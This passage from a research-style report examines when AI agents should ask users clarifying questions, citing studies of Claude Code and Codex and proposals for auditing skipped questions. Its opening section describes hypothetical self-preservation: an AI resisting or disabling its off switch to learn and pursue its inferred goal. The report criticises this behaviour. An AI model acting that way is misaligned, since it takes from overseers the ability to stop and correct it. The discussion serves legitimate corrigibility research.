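In Arbital's example, an AI doesn't know which of three goals is the true one. It pursues the first until it notices its programmers approaching the shutdown button, and infers that the true goal must be the second or the third. Suppose a compromise between those two is worth 4 whichever is true, while the humans, who know the true goal, would achieve 6 without the AI. Shutting down is therefore better than compromising. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is true, and achieve 10 by pursuing it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even before it learns which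 of the two goals is true.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn the true goal from observation might block this option, but Arbital argues that this belief conflicts with the reason for deferring. The AI should defer to humans only if their actions tend to serve the true goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a version of the problem. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal, and they say that if there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

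Defenders of the approach reply that a fully updated AI is dangerous only if it has updated to the wrong goal. If the true goal was among the possibilities it started with, and it interprets human behavior correctly, it should end up wanting what people want. Its refusal to shut down would then be like a parent's refusal to obey a toddler in a rage. Arbital agrees that a reliable way to learn the right values would make the off switch unnecessary, but argues that nobody has one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color and is unsure only about the color. This AI would have reason to ask people about colors but not to let them stop it from making paperclips.

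Another reply is that a system may have a lot to learn for a long time, so the incentive could last through the period when people most need it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find Yudkowsky's objection compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about the goal matters only while there is information left to gain.

The objection seems sound for a system that can plan around its own future learning. It is weaker for the ordinary questions in this report's examples, because each new request brings an intent the agent could not have learned in advance. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the system is wrong about its goal, and in those cases people can't trust its calculations to preserve the switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) starts from the same concern, that the first version of an advanced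 system may contain errors and should still accept redirection. Developers can therefore let an agent calculate whether a question about a report is worth asking, but its estimates should not control whether people can stop it.

### The person who answers

The formula treats a person's reliability as fixed, but it depends partly on how the agent asks. Suppose the user who was right 80% of the time knew which report she wanted in 80% of cases and admitted it when she didn't. The agent would then expect to lose 2 in one case out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.4. Asking would be worth 2 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, instead of the −1 for a user who is wrong 20% of the time and doesn't say she is unsure. An agent should therefore make it easy to answer "I don't know".

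Poor wording can also make a question useless. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I go ahead with report A?" and half of the people who want B say yes out of haste or politeness. The expected loss after the answer is then 1, and the value of asking falls from 1 to 0. A list of options can also mislead if it leaves out what the user wants. Dong and colleagues limit their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that it can work through every possible answer. If the user wants report C and the agent offers only A and B, even an honest answer will point to the wrong report.

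If she answers inconsistently, the agent can ask again. Suppose the user who is right 80% of the time makes independent errors. If the agent asks a second time whenever she answers "B", and produces B only if she repeats it, the expected loss falls from 2 to 1.04. If each question adds 0.4 to the loss, this plan still lowers the expected total by about 0.43, whereas asking only the first question raises it by 0.4. The methods of Dong and Nguyen-Hien would not find this plan because they evaluate only one question ahead. Asking again doesn't help if she has misremembered and will repeat the same error. If she constructs her preference on the spot, there may be no settled answer to confirm.

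A reliable answer from one user covers only what that user wants. Suppose a manager tells an agent to move the weekly meeting to seven, and it asks whether she means morning or evening. She answers "morning", which settles her intent, but two of her colleagues take their children to school at that hour. Even if the agent asked them and learned exactly how much the change would inconvenience them, someone would still have to decide how to weigh that inconvenience against her preference, as with the divided annotators. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work.

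In some of these cases, the agent needs permission more than information. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) models what the agent is authorized to do separately from what it believes. A person's answer can then be valuable because it permits an action, even if the agent correctly predicted the answer. But only someone with the relevant authority can give permission. A user can allow an agent to spend her money, but her consent doesn't authorize it to send a colleague's medical records to a supplier, however certain the agent is that she wants it to.

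### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Tests that leave out task details suggest that agents ask too rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined everyday use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

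Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

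The table gives the most common reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share of stops | Why people interrupted it | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
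| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent stopped most often to offer options it had drawn up itself, so leaving out the right one is a practical risk.

Anthropic takes the increase with complexity as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The interruptions give a rough idea of how often the agent should have asked but didn't. Almost a third of them supplied missing context or corrected the agent, which amounts to about 2% or 3% of turns if that share is similar for new and experienced users. The true rate could be lower, because some corrections were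 for plain mistakes that no question would have prevented, or higher, because people must have overlooked some wrong guesses. The figures come from one product, used mostly by programmers, and from models that have since been replaced.

### One person and many agents

Each question is a greater burden on a person who also has to answer questions from other agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports on users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, during a week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% ran just one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point in the week.

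*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two Codex agents. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both are waiting for the same person, who in the paper's model is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Meanwhile, each agent can search the company's records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it.

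Searching the records spares the human an interruption, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, the next search has about an 8% chance. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the human can reply while the agent keeps working, and the agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

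Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone can always pick the right question to answer next, because answering one delays all the others. In the earlier example, a reliable answer about the report was worth 1. If giving that answer delays another agent and the delay loses 3, asking is worth −2, although the first agent's uncertainty hasn't changed. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask, and came within 0.07% of the best possible result.

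In the model, her answers are always correct, however many questions she gets. If she becomes careless as they pile up, each answer becomes less useful just as her attention becomes scarcer. At the extreme, she approves everything without looking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes this case, in which the AI asks, the human simply trusts it, and the outcome is the same as if it hadn't asked, except for the added burden of asking. Anthropic similarly argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, since they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers to ensure that people can see what an agent is doing and intervene when it matters.

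### What to report and what to audit

An agent that reports "0.9 bits, aleatoric" doesn't help its user decide what to do. The agent with the sales report could instead explain its uncertainty in words, as Kirchhof and colleagues recommend. It could tell its user that the request doesn't specify a time zone, that earlier reports don't show which one to use, that the head of sales would know, and that the choice changes which day late-evening orders are counted on. She can then answer, forward the question to the head of sales, or decide that the difference is too small to matter. The explanation also lets her correct the agent if it is wrong about who could help.

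Developers also need to check the cases where an agent decided not to ask. A user's answer shows whether the agent's guess would have been right, but without that answer a wrong guess may never be noticed, so an agent that asks too little can appear well calibrated. Reviewers could take a random sample of these cases and ask users the skipped questions afterwards. If 10 out of 500 guesses were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points.

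A random sample would include few of the decisions that matter most. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so 500 random actions would include about four of them. Reviewers should add more irreversible actions to the sample, because if an agent takes one without asking, a later correction can't undo it.

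When the agent decides not to ask, the log should record why. The agent may have judged that no answer would change its action, that asking would be too burdensome, that the user wouldn't know the answer, or that nobody could. Reviewers can test each reason, and they should be especially suspicious of the last, because the designers may never have listed the person who knows. The log won't show a restriction that the agent never suspected, such as an unstated rule against contacting customers directly. To find those cases, someone who knows the rules has to examine what the agent did, including the actions about which it reported no uncertainty.
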